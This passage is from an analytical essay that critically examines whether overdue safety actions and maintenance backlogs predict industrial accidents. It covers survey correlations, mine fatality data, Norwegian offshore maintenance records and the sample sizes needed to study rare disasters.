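A Level 1 fire at this company caused less than $10,000 of damage and had little effect on people or the environment. Property damage between $10,000 and $150,000 was Level 2, and anything above that was Level 3. Level 3 incidents were so rare that Payne and colleagues left them out. Any major accident would have been in this excluded group.

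Even Level 2 fires were rare, averaging 0.1 per site in the year after the survey, or about six across all 62 sites. Their correlation with prompt correction was close to zero (−0.05), but with so few fires, that result isn't evidence for or against a connection. The stronger correlation of −0.34 is based on roughly 90 small fires.

### Fifteen significant results out of 288

The tables in the paper contain 288 correlations, because the researchers tested 12 statements against three types of incident at four levels of severity in two different years. If none of the statements had any real connection with incidents, about 5 per cent of the correlations, or 14, would still be significant on average. Payne and colleagues mark 15. (They don't discuss these totals, which come from counting the entries in their tables.)

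Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so a researcher who runs hundreds can expect several. Readers who see only the significant results cannot tell which are false alarms.

The 15 results don't look random, though. All are negative, whereas chance should produce about as many positive correlations as negative ones. They also involve only three of the 12 statements. Nine are for housekeeping, five for prompt correction and one for backlogs.

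The 288 tests overlap, so this pattern is not the strong evidence it would be if they were independent. A fire that damages property counts as both a fire and property damage. Employees who think their site is tidy may also think that it fixes problems quickly. A coincidence, such as an untidy site having an unlucky year, could therefore produce several significant correlations at once. Overlap doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them more likely to occur together.

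Only half of the correlations test whether safety measures predict later incidents. Of these 144, five are significant, and about seven would be expected by chance. Of the 144 correlations with earlier incidents, ten are significant. The only evidence that prompt correction predicts incidents is that two of its 12 correlations with later incidents are significant. If the statement about prompt correction were unrelated to later incidents and the 12 tests were independent, two or more would be significant about 12 per cent of the time.

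The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy when many tests are run, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 288 tests, a result passes only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 5,760 attempts. The strongest correlation in the tables, −0.44 between housekeeping and later Level 1 fires, does not pass, because chance would produce one that strong about once in 2,800 attempts. The correlation of −0.34 between prompt correction and the same fires also fails, since chance would produce one that strong about once in 150 attempts.

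This remedy is too strict when tests overlap, so failing it doesn't prove that the results are due to chance. The −0.34 would be fairly persuasive if Payne and colleagues had announced beforehand that prompt correction would predict small fires. But one of their aims was to find which statements predicted best, and a result found that way needs to be confirmed at another company.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

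Even if the correlations are real, they could have little to do with late repairs. Payne and colleagues used the number of incidents at each site without adjusting for site size. Larger sites probably have more small fires, and if their employees also tend to be more critical of management, sites with more fires will tend to have lower scores even if every site makes repairs equally fast.

A few unusual sites may also have influenced the results. The 62 sites averaged nine environmental near misses in the year after the survey, or about 560 in total. The spread around that average is so wide that at least one site must have reported about 240 of them. That site may have been dangerous, or its staff may have been unusually careful about reporting. The usual significance test is less reliable when incidents are this unevenly distributed.

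The correlations also barely differ between the two years. For prompt correction and Level 1 fires, r was −0.35 before the survey and −0.34 after it. One explanation is that some sites have more fires every year and their employees know it. In that case the survey might help a company decide which sites to inspect first, but it would not predict a change at any one site. Last year's number of fires could be just as good a guide for inspections. Payne and colleagues did not test whether survey scores improve on a forecast that uses only past fires.

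Employees can also judge only the problems they know about. They notice a pump that has dripped for six months, but they are unlikely to know that a relief valve has jammed. At Geismar, staff seem to have believed they had fixed the missing protection on the reboilers, so they might well have agreed that their site corrected problems promptly. Payne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure corrective actions directly, though they think employees' answers probably reflect those actions.

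The word "backlogs" is also ambiguous, because an employee could take it to mean late repairs, unfinished paperwork or too much work in general. Payne and colleagues discuss it partly as a problem of excessive workload and stress.

### Twelve years of records from US mines

A much larger study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), used recorded events instead of opinions. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) examined 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 to see whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted a death there in the next. Nearly three-quarters of the mines were stone quarries or sand and gravel pits, and 18 per cent were coal mines.

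American mines must report injuries to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and unplanned explosions. Yorio and colleagues counted these events as near misses. They could follow each mine from year to year because it has a permanent identification number. They also adjusted for the hours worked at each mine, which were the strongest predictor of a death.

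The table shows how much each additional event in one year raised the odds of at least one death in the next. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, which indicates how uncertain each estimate is.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio per event | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1.13 | 0.83–1.54 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.02 | 1.01–1.03 |
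| Other reportable injury | 1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Near miss | 1.03 | 1.01–1.05 |

These effects are small. The published totals imply about 2.3 fatal events per 1,000 mines per year. One extra near miss would raise that to about 2.4, and ten would raise it to about 3.1. The estimate for disabling injuries is too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

In an earlier study covering 2000–2012, Yorio and a colleague found the reverse of the later result. Disabling injuries predicted deaths, but less serious injuries did not. Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies, and the two samples overlapped.

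Very few of the 413 fatal events were major accidents, and 392 involved a single death. The other 21 included the 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people but which the researchers counted as one event. The findings are therefore mostly about everyday mining deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite a review of 23,000 serious incidents, which concluded that minor accidents reveal the causes of severe ones only when both involve the same type of hazard. For example, a roof fall that hurts nobody may help predict a fatal one, but a sprained ankle probably doesn't help predict an explosion.

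In other industries, the relationship is sometimes reversed. Yorio and colleagues describe research in which airlines that reported more incidents had fewer deaths, and US states with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. One likely reason is that some organisations record more of their problems than others. These differences in recording can also distort lists of corrective actions.

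Mines also reported 67 per cent more near misses in the year after a death, perhaps because people became more willing to report them. Yorio and colleagues mention two smaller studies in which safety measures and incidents predicted each other. At 28 offshore installations, employees' views of safety predicted incidents over the next 12 months, and incidents over the previous 12 months predicted those views. On a large construction project, safety meetings and audits predicted later injury rates, and injury rates predicted the number of later meetings and audits. Any study of overdue actions would also have to account for effects in both directions, since accidents create new corrective actions.

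The mining data don't include overdue actions, but they show that a regulator can link a warning sign at thousands of sites to what happened there a year later, adjusting for site size. If mines also had to report how many safety repairs were late, researchers could run the same analysis with that number.

### A cracked pipe at an ammonia plant

In *Predicting major hazard accidents in the process industry based on organizational factors*, Schmitz, Reniers and colleagues (2021) considered overdue actions directly but did not test them statistically. They studied two ammonia plants in the Netherlands belonging to OCI Nitrogen, where Schmitz worked, to find out whether information about how well a company manages its safety barriers could predict a major accident.

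Their main example is a near-accident in 2018. An operator smelled ammonia on his round, and staff found a pipe leaking ammonia and a flammable gas mixture. They shut the plant down and discovered a crack along a weld, which in places went through the 50-millimetre wall.

The trouble began in 2012, when workers replaced that section of pipe. They measured the new piece incorrectly and forced it into line before welding, which left the weld under permanent stress. A special welding procedure should have prevented this, but supervisors relied on what people told them instead of checking the work themselves. The plant's engineers also did not know that hydrogen could crack this pipe during start-ups and shutdowns.

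Schmitz and colleagues list questions an auditor could have asked, such as how supervisors checked that welders followed the procedure. They conclude that it is "conceivable" that such questions would have led to an investigation that prevented the leak. This is reasonable, but they wrote the questions after learning the cause. They did not apply them to similar pipes that had not cracked, so they could not tell how often the questions would raise a false alarm.

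In their own case, a count of overdue actions would probably have been useless. They do not mention any overdue action on the pipe, and nobody could have assigned one for the hydrogen problem before knowing it existed. The near-accident resembles the 2022 fire at Toledo, where nobody had assigned an action for the crucial problem either.

Schmitz and colleagues still include overdue actions in their example targets for inspection and testing. One target is that no action should be more than a month overdue, and another is that inspectors should complete 90 per cent of inspections on time and correctly at the first attempt. Schmitz and colleagues call these numbers indicative and say that researchers need to examine more past accidents to validate them. A company that adopts the one-month limit would be relying on expert judgement, since nobody has shown that the risk rises sharply after a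 month.

They also advise companies to audit the quality of their safety management before relying on numbers. They cite the Norwegian researcher Jan Erik Vinnem's example that a site may have no overdue inspections and still be unacceptably dangerous if it schedules them too far apart, while a site that inspects very often may be able to tolerate some delay.

### What reviews of the research found

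*Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) covers studies published since 2010 that compared a leading indicator with later or simultaneous harm. A team from the York Health Economics Consortium carried out the review, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, paid for it. The team screened 4,339 records and kept 48 studies, 18 of them about construction and 13 about energy.

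Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues judged that 27 of the 48 studies found evidence linking at least some indicators to better safety. In 20 others it was unclear whether there was an effect, and one found none. But most studies ran several analyses, and no study found support for the indicators in all of them, so the multiple-comparisons problem applies across this whole field too.

The reviewers also rated the risk that a study's methods had distorted its results as low in seven studies, moderate in 27 and high in 14. None of the 48 was a controlled experiment. Twelve compared safety before and after a company made a change, a method that can make a useless change look effective. If a site that normally has four accidents a year introduces a new checklist after a year with eight, the number will probably fall the next year whether or not the checklist works.

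Little of this evidence concerns explosions or toxic releases. Twenty-five studies measured injuries, the most common outcome, while 18 measured accidents and 14 measured incidents. The review has no separate category for process safety events.

The review also has no separate category for overdue or completed corrective actions, even though the reviewers give "corrective action measurements" as an example of a leading indicator. Some of the 25 studies that combined several indicators may have included them. The review could also have missed relevant work. Its search covered only papers that used the idea of leading indicators, so a paper about late inspections that never mentioned the term would not have appeared. The reviewers also could not obtain 50 of the 266 papers they wanted to read in full.

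Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) were more pessimistic in their review of process safety, *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*. They found many publications about such indicators but little empirical research. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated the connection that should exist between leading and lagging indicators, and that most published indicators are not "solid" enough. Their review mainly discusses accident theories and draws heavily on their own earlier articles. The same four researchers wrote the ammonia plant study, so the two papers are not independent.

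*Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016), a paper on oil and gas construction projects, states that no earlier research had confirmed that the proposed indicators could predict safety performance. That statement concerns contractor safety, not explosions at working plants. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a professional body based in Britain, recommends tracking leading measures, but its safety centre warns that they are "not predictive of the future". IChemE says much the same about lagging measures.

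The US refining industry is the obvious place to look for better evidence, because companies there already report releases under RP 754. John Mendeloff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues published an evaluation of RP 754 indicators in 2013. That June he also testified to a California task force on refinery safety (Mendeloff (2013), in *Refinery Process Safety Performance and Models of Government-Industry Relations*). A RAND memo to the task force summarises suggestions for how regulators could use leading indicators, which is a separate question from whether the indicators predict accidents. API's survey doesn't count overdue actions, so it cannot show whether they predict releases, but researchers could use it to study whether smaller releases predict larger ones.

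### The test that is missing

None of these studies compares recorded overdue actions at many company sites with later process accidents. One Norwegian correlation study uses a regulator's maintenance records instead. Companies may have made such comparisons privately, and others may exist under different names, but the published evidence that overdue counts predict accidents currently relies on substitute measures such as employees' opinions.

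The company in Payne and colleagues' study already had a central database of incidents at all its sites. A company like this could run a better study without much new work if it also kept a central record of corrective actions. Its analysts could look up how many actions were overdue at each site on the first day of a year and count the releases and fires during that year. They would need to adjust for hours worked, the number of inspections and the previous year's incidents.

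Researchers should choose one main test before seeing the results. For example, they could predict that sites with more overdue repairs on safety-critical equipment would have more releases per hour worked. If they also test the percentage overdue, the average age and the hours of undone work, they should report every result, including those that show no link.

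## Regulators' records of maintenance left undone

Every operator on the Norwegian shelf reports its undone maintenance and its incidents to the same regulator, Havtil, so Norway has much of the data for the missing test. SINTEF, a research institute, and Safetec, a consultancy, analysed these records and concluded that sites with more undone repairs had more incidents. However, only about 2 per cent of the undone repair work offshore was overdue, and most of the incidents were dropped objects and lifting mishaps, not leaks or fires.

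### What Norwegian operators report

The annual reporting programme is known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, traces it to a dispute in the late 1990s. Unions and the authorities feared that offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while company managers claimed it had never been safer. Vinnem, who developed the programme's methods, writes that both sides quickly accepted the figures in its first report in 2001.

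Operators have reported maintenance figures since 2009. They now report 13 measures, which cover how much equipment each facility has, how many hours of work its crews did, and how many they left undone. The table shows the measures of undone work.

| Measure | What it includes | Separate figure for safety-critical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Late preventive maintenance | Scheduled inspections, tests and servicing past their deadline | Yes |
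| Overdue corrective maintenance | Repairs past their deadline, averaged over the 12 month-ends | Yes |
| Total undone corrective maintenance | All identified repairs not done by 31 December, whether due or not | No |

Operators decide which of their equipment is safety-critical, meaning that it is intended to prevent or limit an accident. According to Havtil (2025), they use almost identical methods, but the share they class as critical varies considerably, and some facilities have not classified everything. A facility can therefore report few hours of overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment either because it is up to date or because it classes little of its equipment as critical.

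The total hours of undone repairs count an hour of work on a gas detector the same as an hour of repainting. Havtil (2026) began to show work on surfaces, fireproofing and insulation separately in the figures for 2025. The operators' figures for this group are lower than Havtil's audits of some operators suggest.

### A growing backlog with fewer overdue hours

In 2023 the permanent offshore facilities had about 2.4 million hours of undone repairs, according to Havtil's *Risikonivå*, the full Norwegian report that contains the study. That equals about 8 per cent of all hours worked on production facilities that year. Only about 50,000 hours of the repairs were overdue. Onshore plants had more than 600,000 hours of undone repairs, of which about 21,000 were overdue.

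The offshore total had also risen for three years, while the overdue hours had fallen for four. A manager who looked only at overdue repairs would have concluded that the industry was catching up.

One reason for the difference is that operators can move deadlines. In 2024 Havtil's inspectors found a work order that had been rescheduled 15 times since 2018. In an earlier audit, they found a facility rescheduling 30 per cent of its work orders every month. A rescheduled repair no longer counts as overdue, but it still counts towards the total of undone work. In the refinery example, the work on the thin pipe was still part of the 400 undone hours after it was deferred.

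In 2022, gas leaked on the Statfjord B platform from pipework that had corroded from the outside. Staff had reported the need for repairs as early as 2019, but the operator moved the deadline. Norwegian investigators thought the pipes had probably corroded through before the platform restarted after a maintenance shutdown.

Operators can also give a repair low priority from the start. If an inspector judges that a fault has only slightly weakened a piece of safety-critical equipment, the repair can wait. Somebody then has to notice if the fault gets worse, which is difficult when the list of repairs is long. At one facility, most of the work orders had no priority at all. Havtil also found safety-critical equipment there that had lost much of its function but was still low priority for repair.

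The total falls if an operator reclassifies a repair as a modification project, and it leaves out reported faults until somebody turns them into work orders. Many of the hours are rough estimates. At one facility, about a third of the work orders had only a figure that the maintenance software had filled in automatically. When inspectors asked in 2015 why a total had fallen, they learned that the main reason was that records had been tidied, including by cancelling jobs and entering new estimates, and not that repairs had been completed.

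SINTEF and Safetec used total backlog hours, not overdue hours. They therefore tested whether the size or growth of a backlog is associated with incidents, and almost all of that backlog was work not yet due.

### How the study compared facilities

Metcalfe and colleagues examined incidents and looked for maintenance among the causes. SINTEF and Safetec covered permanent offshore facilities and onshore plants from 2015 to 2023, but not mobile drilling rigs. They included facilities with few incidents, so they avoided choosing cases by whether an incident had occurred.

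They chose incidents that maintenance could plausibly affect and that were common enough to analyse. Offshore, these were:

- unignited leaks of oil or gas;
- serious injuries and deaths;
- crane and lifting incidents;
- dropped objects.

Only the leaks are among Havtil's indicators of major accident risk. The researchers left out damage to structures, risers and pipelines because there were too few cases. No offshore leak had ignited. For onshore facilities, they used the same four types and added ignited leaks.

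Dropped objects and lifting incidents are far more common than leaks of more than 0.1 kilograms per second. Havtil's yearly figures for fixed facilities add up to 2,479 dropped objects and 775 lifting incidents in 2015–2023. According to Vinnem, there were between five and ten such leaks a year until 2022 and four in 2023, so there were fewer than 90 over the same nine years. If one facility has more incidents than its neighbours, nearly all of the extra incidents are likely to be dropped objects and lifting incidents.

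The researchers compared the incidents with the number of hours of undone repairs at each facility. They also used the trend in those hours from 2019 to 2023, because the raw hours partly reflect a facility's size and operators interpret the definition differently. Two people independently judged from charts whether each facility's hours were rising, and a check that compared three-year averages gave similar results.

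The researchers classed 24 facilities as rising and 36 as level or falling. Another 26 had too few years of data. (These numbers add up to 86, but the report's table gives a total of 85.) The researchers then plotted the figures and calculated correlations between undone repairs and incidents.

### More incidents than expected

According to Havtil's summary, facilities with a large or growing total of undone repairs had more incidents than expected. In its press release, Havtil makes a slightly narrower claim, linking incidents to a growing total offshore and to an excessive total onshore.

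The "expected" number of incidents is the number there would be if undone repairs made no difference. For example, 24 of the 60 facilities with a clear trend had rising totals, so if they were similar in size to the others, they should have had about 40 per cent of the incidents. A clearly higher share would be evidence of a connection between undone repairs and incidents.

Havtil's summary doesn't include a risk ratio or any other figure for how many more incidents the facilities with growing totals had. The connection could be weak, since even a weak connection can be statistically significant when there are thousands of dropped objects. The summary also doesn't break the result down by type of incident, so the finding is hard to apply to explosions. A dropped spanner and a gas leak have little in common, though poor planning might contribute to both.

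A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to find a connection with leaks. Suppose the 60 facilities had 50 leaks between them, so that 20 would be expected at the 24 facilities with rising totals. Those 24 would need at least 27 leaks for the probability of so many arising by chance to fall below 5 per cent. Their leak rate would then be almost 1.8 times the rate at the other facilities, so a real but smaller difference could go undetected.

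The multiple-comparisons problem applies here too, since four types of offshore incident, five types of onshore incident and two measures of undone repairs make 18 possible comparisons. However, the researchers started from a stated hypothesis rather than simply searching the data for whatever correlated best. They proposed that a growing total of undone repairs is a sign of poor planning and preparation, which would raise the risk of accidents.

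By Havtil's definition, which excludes helicopter accidents, Norway has had no major accident on an offshore facility since 1990. The study therefore could not show whether undone repairs predict major accidents.

### Which came first

The study's comparison of trends cannot show that the undone repairs came before the incidents. The researchers needed figures up to the end of 2023 to decide whether a facility's total was rising, and every incident they analysed had happened by then.

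The number of hours of undone maintenance could show whether overdue work predicts incidents, but only if the researchers compared each year's figure with the next year's incidents. Operators report the total as it stands on 31 December, after that year's incidents have happened, and an incident can itself add repairs to the list. Havtil does not state in its summary that the study used the following year's incidents.

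SINTEF and Safetec point out that a fault can lie hidden for years before it contributes to an incident, and that the delay can differ even between two incidents of the same type. On Statfjord B, about three years passed between the first reports and the leak. The study concludes that analyses must take this delay into account. However, researchers who try delays of one, two and three years and report the best result make the problem of multiple comparisons worse.

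Even so, researchers could use RNNP's data for a fairer test by comparing each facility's year-end total with its leaks the following year. They could do the same with overdue repairs on safety-critical equipment, which operators already report separately.

### Other explanations for the connection

Careful record-keeping could produce the same result, because staff who report every worn bracket probably also report every bolt that falls on the deck. This explanation is more plausible for dropped objects than for large leaks, which are hard to overlook.

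Differences between companies are another possible explanation. In 2023 one operator had 72 per cent of the undone hours offshore and another had 22 per cent. This is partly because they run many facilities, and the differences are much smaller per facility. But if one of these companies also reports incidents unusually thoroughly, or lifts unusually heavy loads, the national data could show a connection between undone hours and incidents that has nothing to do with undone repairs. Comparing facilities within one company would largely avoid this problem.

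Age might also matter, because old equipment may both need more repairs and fail more often. Among 23 single platforms that stand on the seabed, older ones tended to have more undone work, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was only 0.21 for floating facilities and close to zero for groups of linked platforms. There were also old facilities with very few hours of undone work, although some of these had little or no activity.

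SINTEF and Safetec note that a long list of outstanding maintenance may also lead to more maintenance activity, which can contribute to incidents. A facility could therefore have more dropped objects because it is catching up on that work.

Some facilities cannot clear their maintenance backlog with their normal crews, and they have too few beds for extra workers unless they hire a floating hotel. A growing backlog at such a facility may reflect this shortage of beds rather than managers' neglect of safety.

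### What workers thought

RNNP also surveys workers every two years. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of those who answered agreed that deficient maintenance had led to poorer safety. SINTEF and Safetec found that this view was more common at facilities with a large total of undone repairs. (In another part of the English summary, Havtil writes that it was more common at facilities with more *performed* maintenance. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the chapter on the study and the press release.)

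This finding is some evidence that the reported hours reflect conditions workers can see. It is weaker evidence that safety was actually worse, because workers who know the repair list is long may assume that safety has suffered. About one in five workers who received the 2023 questionnaire answered it. Some respondents did not normally work on the facility where they filled it in, and some did not specify which platform in a linked group they worked on.

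Workers' ratings also do not simply rise and fall with the amount of maintenance. *Risikonivå* describes an earlier study in which DNV, a Norwegian risk consultancy, speculated that maintenance cuts between 2013 and 2017 had caused workers' poor ratings in 2017 and 2019. But the ratings were still poor in 2021 and 2023, after crews had started doing more maintenance again.

### Two national trends

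At the end of 2024, the permanent facilities had more repairs left undone than at any time since the series began in 2015. This backlog could be compared with RNNP's overall indicator of major accident risk.

The indicator is based on near-misses that could have become major accidents, such as gas leaks, loss of control over a well, or a ship on course to hit a platform. Each near-miss has a weight, the number of deaths experts would expect from such an event on that type of facility. Havtil adds up the weights, divides the sum by the hours worked, and sets the value for 2005 at 100. As an invented example, suppose one year has ten small leaks with a weight of 0.01 each and one serious loss of well control with a weight of 0.4. The sum is 0.5, and four-fifths of it comes from a single event. Because one event can account for most of a year's total, Havtil prefers three-year averages.

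The table shows recent figures from Havtil and from its previous year's report. The 2023 counts of near-misses and leaks come from Vinnem.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undone repairs on permanent facilities | About 2.4 million hours | 8.5% more than in 2023 | Roughly as in 2024 |
| Late preventive maintenance | As in 2022 | As in 2023 | Nearly twice 2024 |
| Near-misses with major accident potential | 26 | 32 | 32 |
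| Leaks above 0.1 kg per second | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted major accident indicator | – | Higher than in 2023 | Slightly lower than in 2024 |

The table gives mixed evidence on whether overdue maintenance is connected to risk. Undone repairs and the risk indicator both rose in 2024, but in 2025 the indicator fell slightly while late preventive maintenance nearly doubled. Near-misses have stayed at a stable level since 2013, even though undone repairs have grown since 2019.

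This is weak evidence, because the yearly numbers of near-misses are so small that an increase from 26 to 32 could easily be due to chance. There are also only 11 year-end totals of undone repairs, and some of the changes in them come from reporting. The total rose sharply in 2019 partly because reporting routines changed, and it appeared to rise in 2025 mainly because one operator had started to include more types of fault.

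The two trends also measure different things. Of the 32 near-misses in 2025, 15 involved loss of well control, and only five were leaks from process equipment. The indicator covers mobile drilling rigs, but the total of undone repairs does not. In the most serious near-miss of 2025, water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor of a mobile rig during a cutting operation. Repairs on the permanent platforms could not have prevented it.

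Even accurate national totals can hide what happens at individual facilities. Suppose there are two groups of 50 platforms, and each group has 50 incidents a year and the same number of undone repairs. Better training then cuts incidents by 40 per cent everywhere. In the first group, undone repairs double and push incidents back up by a fifth, to 36. In the second group, undone repairs stay level and incidents fall to 30. Nationally, undone repairs have risen by half, while incidents have fallen from 100 to 66. The extra undone repairs caused six incidents, but someone who saw only the national figures might conclude that they were harmless.

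The onshore figures have the same weakness. The plants' undone repairs reached a record high in 2023. Two years later, their indicators of incidents with major accident potential were at the lowest level on record, according to Havtil's *Annual Report 2025*. This is compatible with the study's finding that onshore plants with excessive undone repairs had more incidents than other plants.

RNNP also collects results from tests of safety equipment, which are closer to what Hopkins recommends counting. In 2025 an average of 2.5 per cent of relief valves failed their tests, below the industry limit of 4 per cent. Emergency shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that carry oil and gas up from the seabed, failed 1.3 per cent of closure tests, up from 0.6 per cent in 2024 and above the limit of 1 per cent.

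### British platforms and Californian refineries

The public British figures mostly describe one operator or platform at a time. The Magnus platform's safety-critical backlog of 17,800 hours is not directly comparable with the 50,000 overdue hours at all permanent Norwegian facilities combined, because more than half of the Magnus hours were deferred work, which would not count as overdue in Norway. It is also not comparable with Norway's total of undone repairs, which averaged about 32,000 hours per facility, because that total includes work on equipment that is not safety-critical.

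A single figure for Magnus also cannot show whether platforms with larger backlogs have more accidents. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors for HSE's Key Programme 3 (KP3) visited nearly 100 British offshore installations and graded how well companies maintained their safety-critical equipment. Such grades describe the condition of the installations at the time of the visit, but researchers could begin to test whether they predict leaks by comparing them with leaks in the following years.

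California collects figures that are closer to a measure of overdue corrective actions. Its refineries must report past-due inspections and past-due actions from hazard studies and investigations of major incidents. Contra Costa County, which includes Chevron's Richmond refinery, receives such reports from the refineries in its area.

A single county, like BP's group of five refineries, has too few sites for a comparison to prove much. Even data from the whole state might not settle the question. Suppose 15 major incidents happen over several years, and refineries with long lists of overdue maintenance have operated for the same total time as those with short lists. If long lists doubled the risk, about ten of the incidents would happen at the refineries with long lists. But if the lists made no difference, ten or more would still happen there by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

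## How rare disasters limit what any indicator can forecast

Even if the missing test showed that sites with long lists of overdue work have three times as many major accidents as other sites, hardly any of the sites with long lists would have one in the following year, because major accidents are so rare. The result would still be strong, and regulators would have good reason to use it.

Suppose a regulator has flagged 20 per cent of 10,000 hazardous sites for overdue safety work, and the flagged sites have three times the major-accident risk of the others. These numbers are illustrative, but the base rate can come from real data. The Seveso Directive, the EU's law on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, covered 11,059 sites in 2022. According to the European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), there were 62 major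 accidents at such sites in 2019–2022, or about 1.4 per 1,000 sites per year.

The true rate may be somewhat different. The Commission's count leaves out accidents that were still under investigation, so it is probably too low. On the other hand, a fire can qualify as major because it did €2 million of damage to the site, even if it endangered few people. (The Commission also gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, but that figure matches all 87 published events, which include 24 near misses.)

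### Most flagged sites have no accident

At 1.4 per 1,000, the 10,000 sites have 14 major accidents a year. If r is the yearly risk at an unflagged site, the risk at a flagged site is 3r, and the accidents in the two groups must add up to 14:

8,000 × r + 2,000 × 3r = 14

The left side comes to 14,000r, so r is 0.001.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
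| Yearly risk at each site | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Major accidents in a year | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Sites with no major accident | 1,994 | 7,992 | 9,986 |

Of the 2,000 flagged sites, 1,994 have no major accident during the year. Eight of the 14 accidents, or 57 per cent, happen at sites the regulator didn't flag, because there are four times as many of these as flagged sites.

The base rate affects how many flagged sites are false alarms, but not the share of accidents the indicator misses. If one site in 1,000 had a major accident each year, an unflagged site's risk, r, would be 0.001 ÷ 1.4, or 0.07 per cent. A flagged site's risk would be three times that, about 0.21 per cent, so 466 of every 467 flagged sites would have no accident. Unflagged sites would still have 57 per cent of the accidents.

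A better indicator would miss fewer accidents but would still raise many false alarms. Even if all 14 accidents happened at flagged sites, the other 1,986 flagged sites would have none. The regulator could reduce false alarms by flagging fewer sites, but it would then miss more accidents. Suppose it flags only the worst 2 per cent, and their risk is ten times that of the rest. Each flagged site then has a 1.2 per cent risk, and there are about a tenth as many false alarms. But the 200 flagged sites have 2.4 of the 14 accidents on average, so the regulator misses 83 per cent of the accidents.

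A site's own history doesn't help much either. A site that stayed on the flagged list for 50 years would have an 86 per cent chance of no major accident in that time, compared with 95 per cent for a site that was never on it. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) makes the same point about less serious accidents. US sites with large stocks of certain chemicals must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) any accidents that cause injuries, evacuations or other significant harm. The average site had about one such accident every 40 years, so its managers can't tell from these reports alone whether their safety system works.

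### A study would need about 41 accidents

Researchers who pooled many sites could detect the threefold difference. A standard formula, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* takes from a 1983 paper by Schoenfeld, gives the number of accidents they would need:

events needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / [0.2 × 0.8 × (ln 3)²]

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The 0.2 and 0.8 are the shares of flagged and unflagged sites, and ln 3 is the natural logarithm of the risk ratio, about 1.10. The top of the fraction is 7.84 and the bottom is 0.16 × 1.10², or about 0.193, so the answer is about 41 accidents.

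*Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains that the number of events a study needs does not depend on how long the study lasts. A longer study helps only because more accidents happen during it. Observing 41 accidents would take about 29,000 site-years at the European rate, or 41,000 at a rate of one accident per 1,000 sites per year.

The United States had 130 operable refineries on 1 January 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. refining capacity decreased during 2025* (2026). If refineries had accidents at the European rate, researchers would have to watch all of them for about 225 years, or 315 years at the lower rate. Refineries are probably more dangerous than the average Seveso site, since the Seveso directive also covers fuel depots and wholesalers. But even at ten times the European rate, the study would take more than 20 years,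 and many of the refineries would close or change greatly in that time. Two closed in 2025, and a third has since stopped refining.

A study of all hazardous sites in a large region has much better prospects. The EU's 11,059 sites accumulate 29,000 site-years in less than three years, and the 62 accidents of 2019–2022 would have been more than enough. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), an advocacy group's submission, gives 335 reportable accidents with effects outside the site in 2014–2023. The main obstacle at this scale is therefore the lack of counts of overdue actions. The Commission's report has figures on inspections and emergency plans, but none on overdue safety work.

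A weaker connection would take longer to find. If flagged sites had twice the risk of the others instead of three times, the study would need 102 accidents. If they had one and a half times the risk, it would need 298, or about 19 years of European data. Adjusting for differences in the size and type of site would normally require even more accidents.

Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a study that would avoid collecting data from thousands of sites. Researchers would survey employees at 100 US facilities that had an accident of a given type and at 100 similar ones that did not. The questions could cover how promptly each site did maintenance and corrected problems found in audits. If the illustrative numbers held, about 43 of the accident sites and 20 of the others would have been on the flagged list. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000.

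However, employees who have just lived through an accident may judge their site's maintenance more harshly than they would have before it. Rosenthal and colleagues suggested following the same 200 facilities for another five years, which would remove this bias. But if each facility has an accident once every 40 years on average, the study would record only about 25, which may be too few. Maintenance records dated before the accidents would be a better source than a survey, if the companies agreed to release them.

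### Small incidents as stand-ins for disasters

Studying smaller incidents gives results sooner because they happen more often. The table keeps the number of events at 41 and changes only how often they happen. The last column assumes that refineries have each type of event at the rate shown.

| Type of event | Rate at one site | Site-years needed | Years of watching 130 refineries |
|---|---|---|---|
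| Major accident, round figure | 1 in 1,000 a year | 41,000 | 315 |
| Major accident, EU 2019–2022 | 1.4 in 1,000 a year | 29,000 | 225 |
| Accident reportable to EPA | 1 in 40 a year | 1,640 | 13 |
| Small incident | 1 in 10 a year | 410 | 3 |

The rate of one in ten is realistic. Rosenthal and colleagues estimated that British sites under the Seveso rules each had about one "dangerous occurrence" every ten years, usually an escape of a flammable or harmful substance. The 1,200 British sites would have provided 410 site-years in about four months.

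Because major accidents are rare, most of the available studies are about small incidents. Payne and colleagues left out their company's most serious incidents because there were too few to analyse, and the Norwegian correlation is based mostly on dropped objects and lifting mishaps. Small incidents can stand in for major accidents only if overdue work raises the risk of both.

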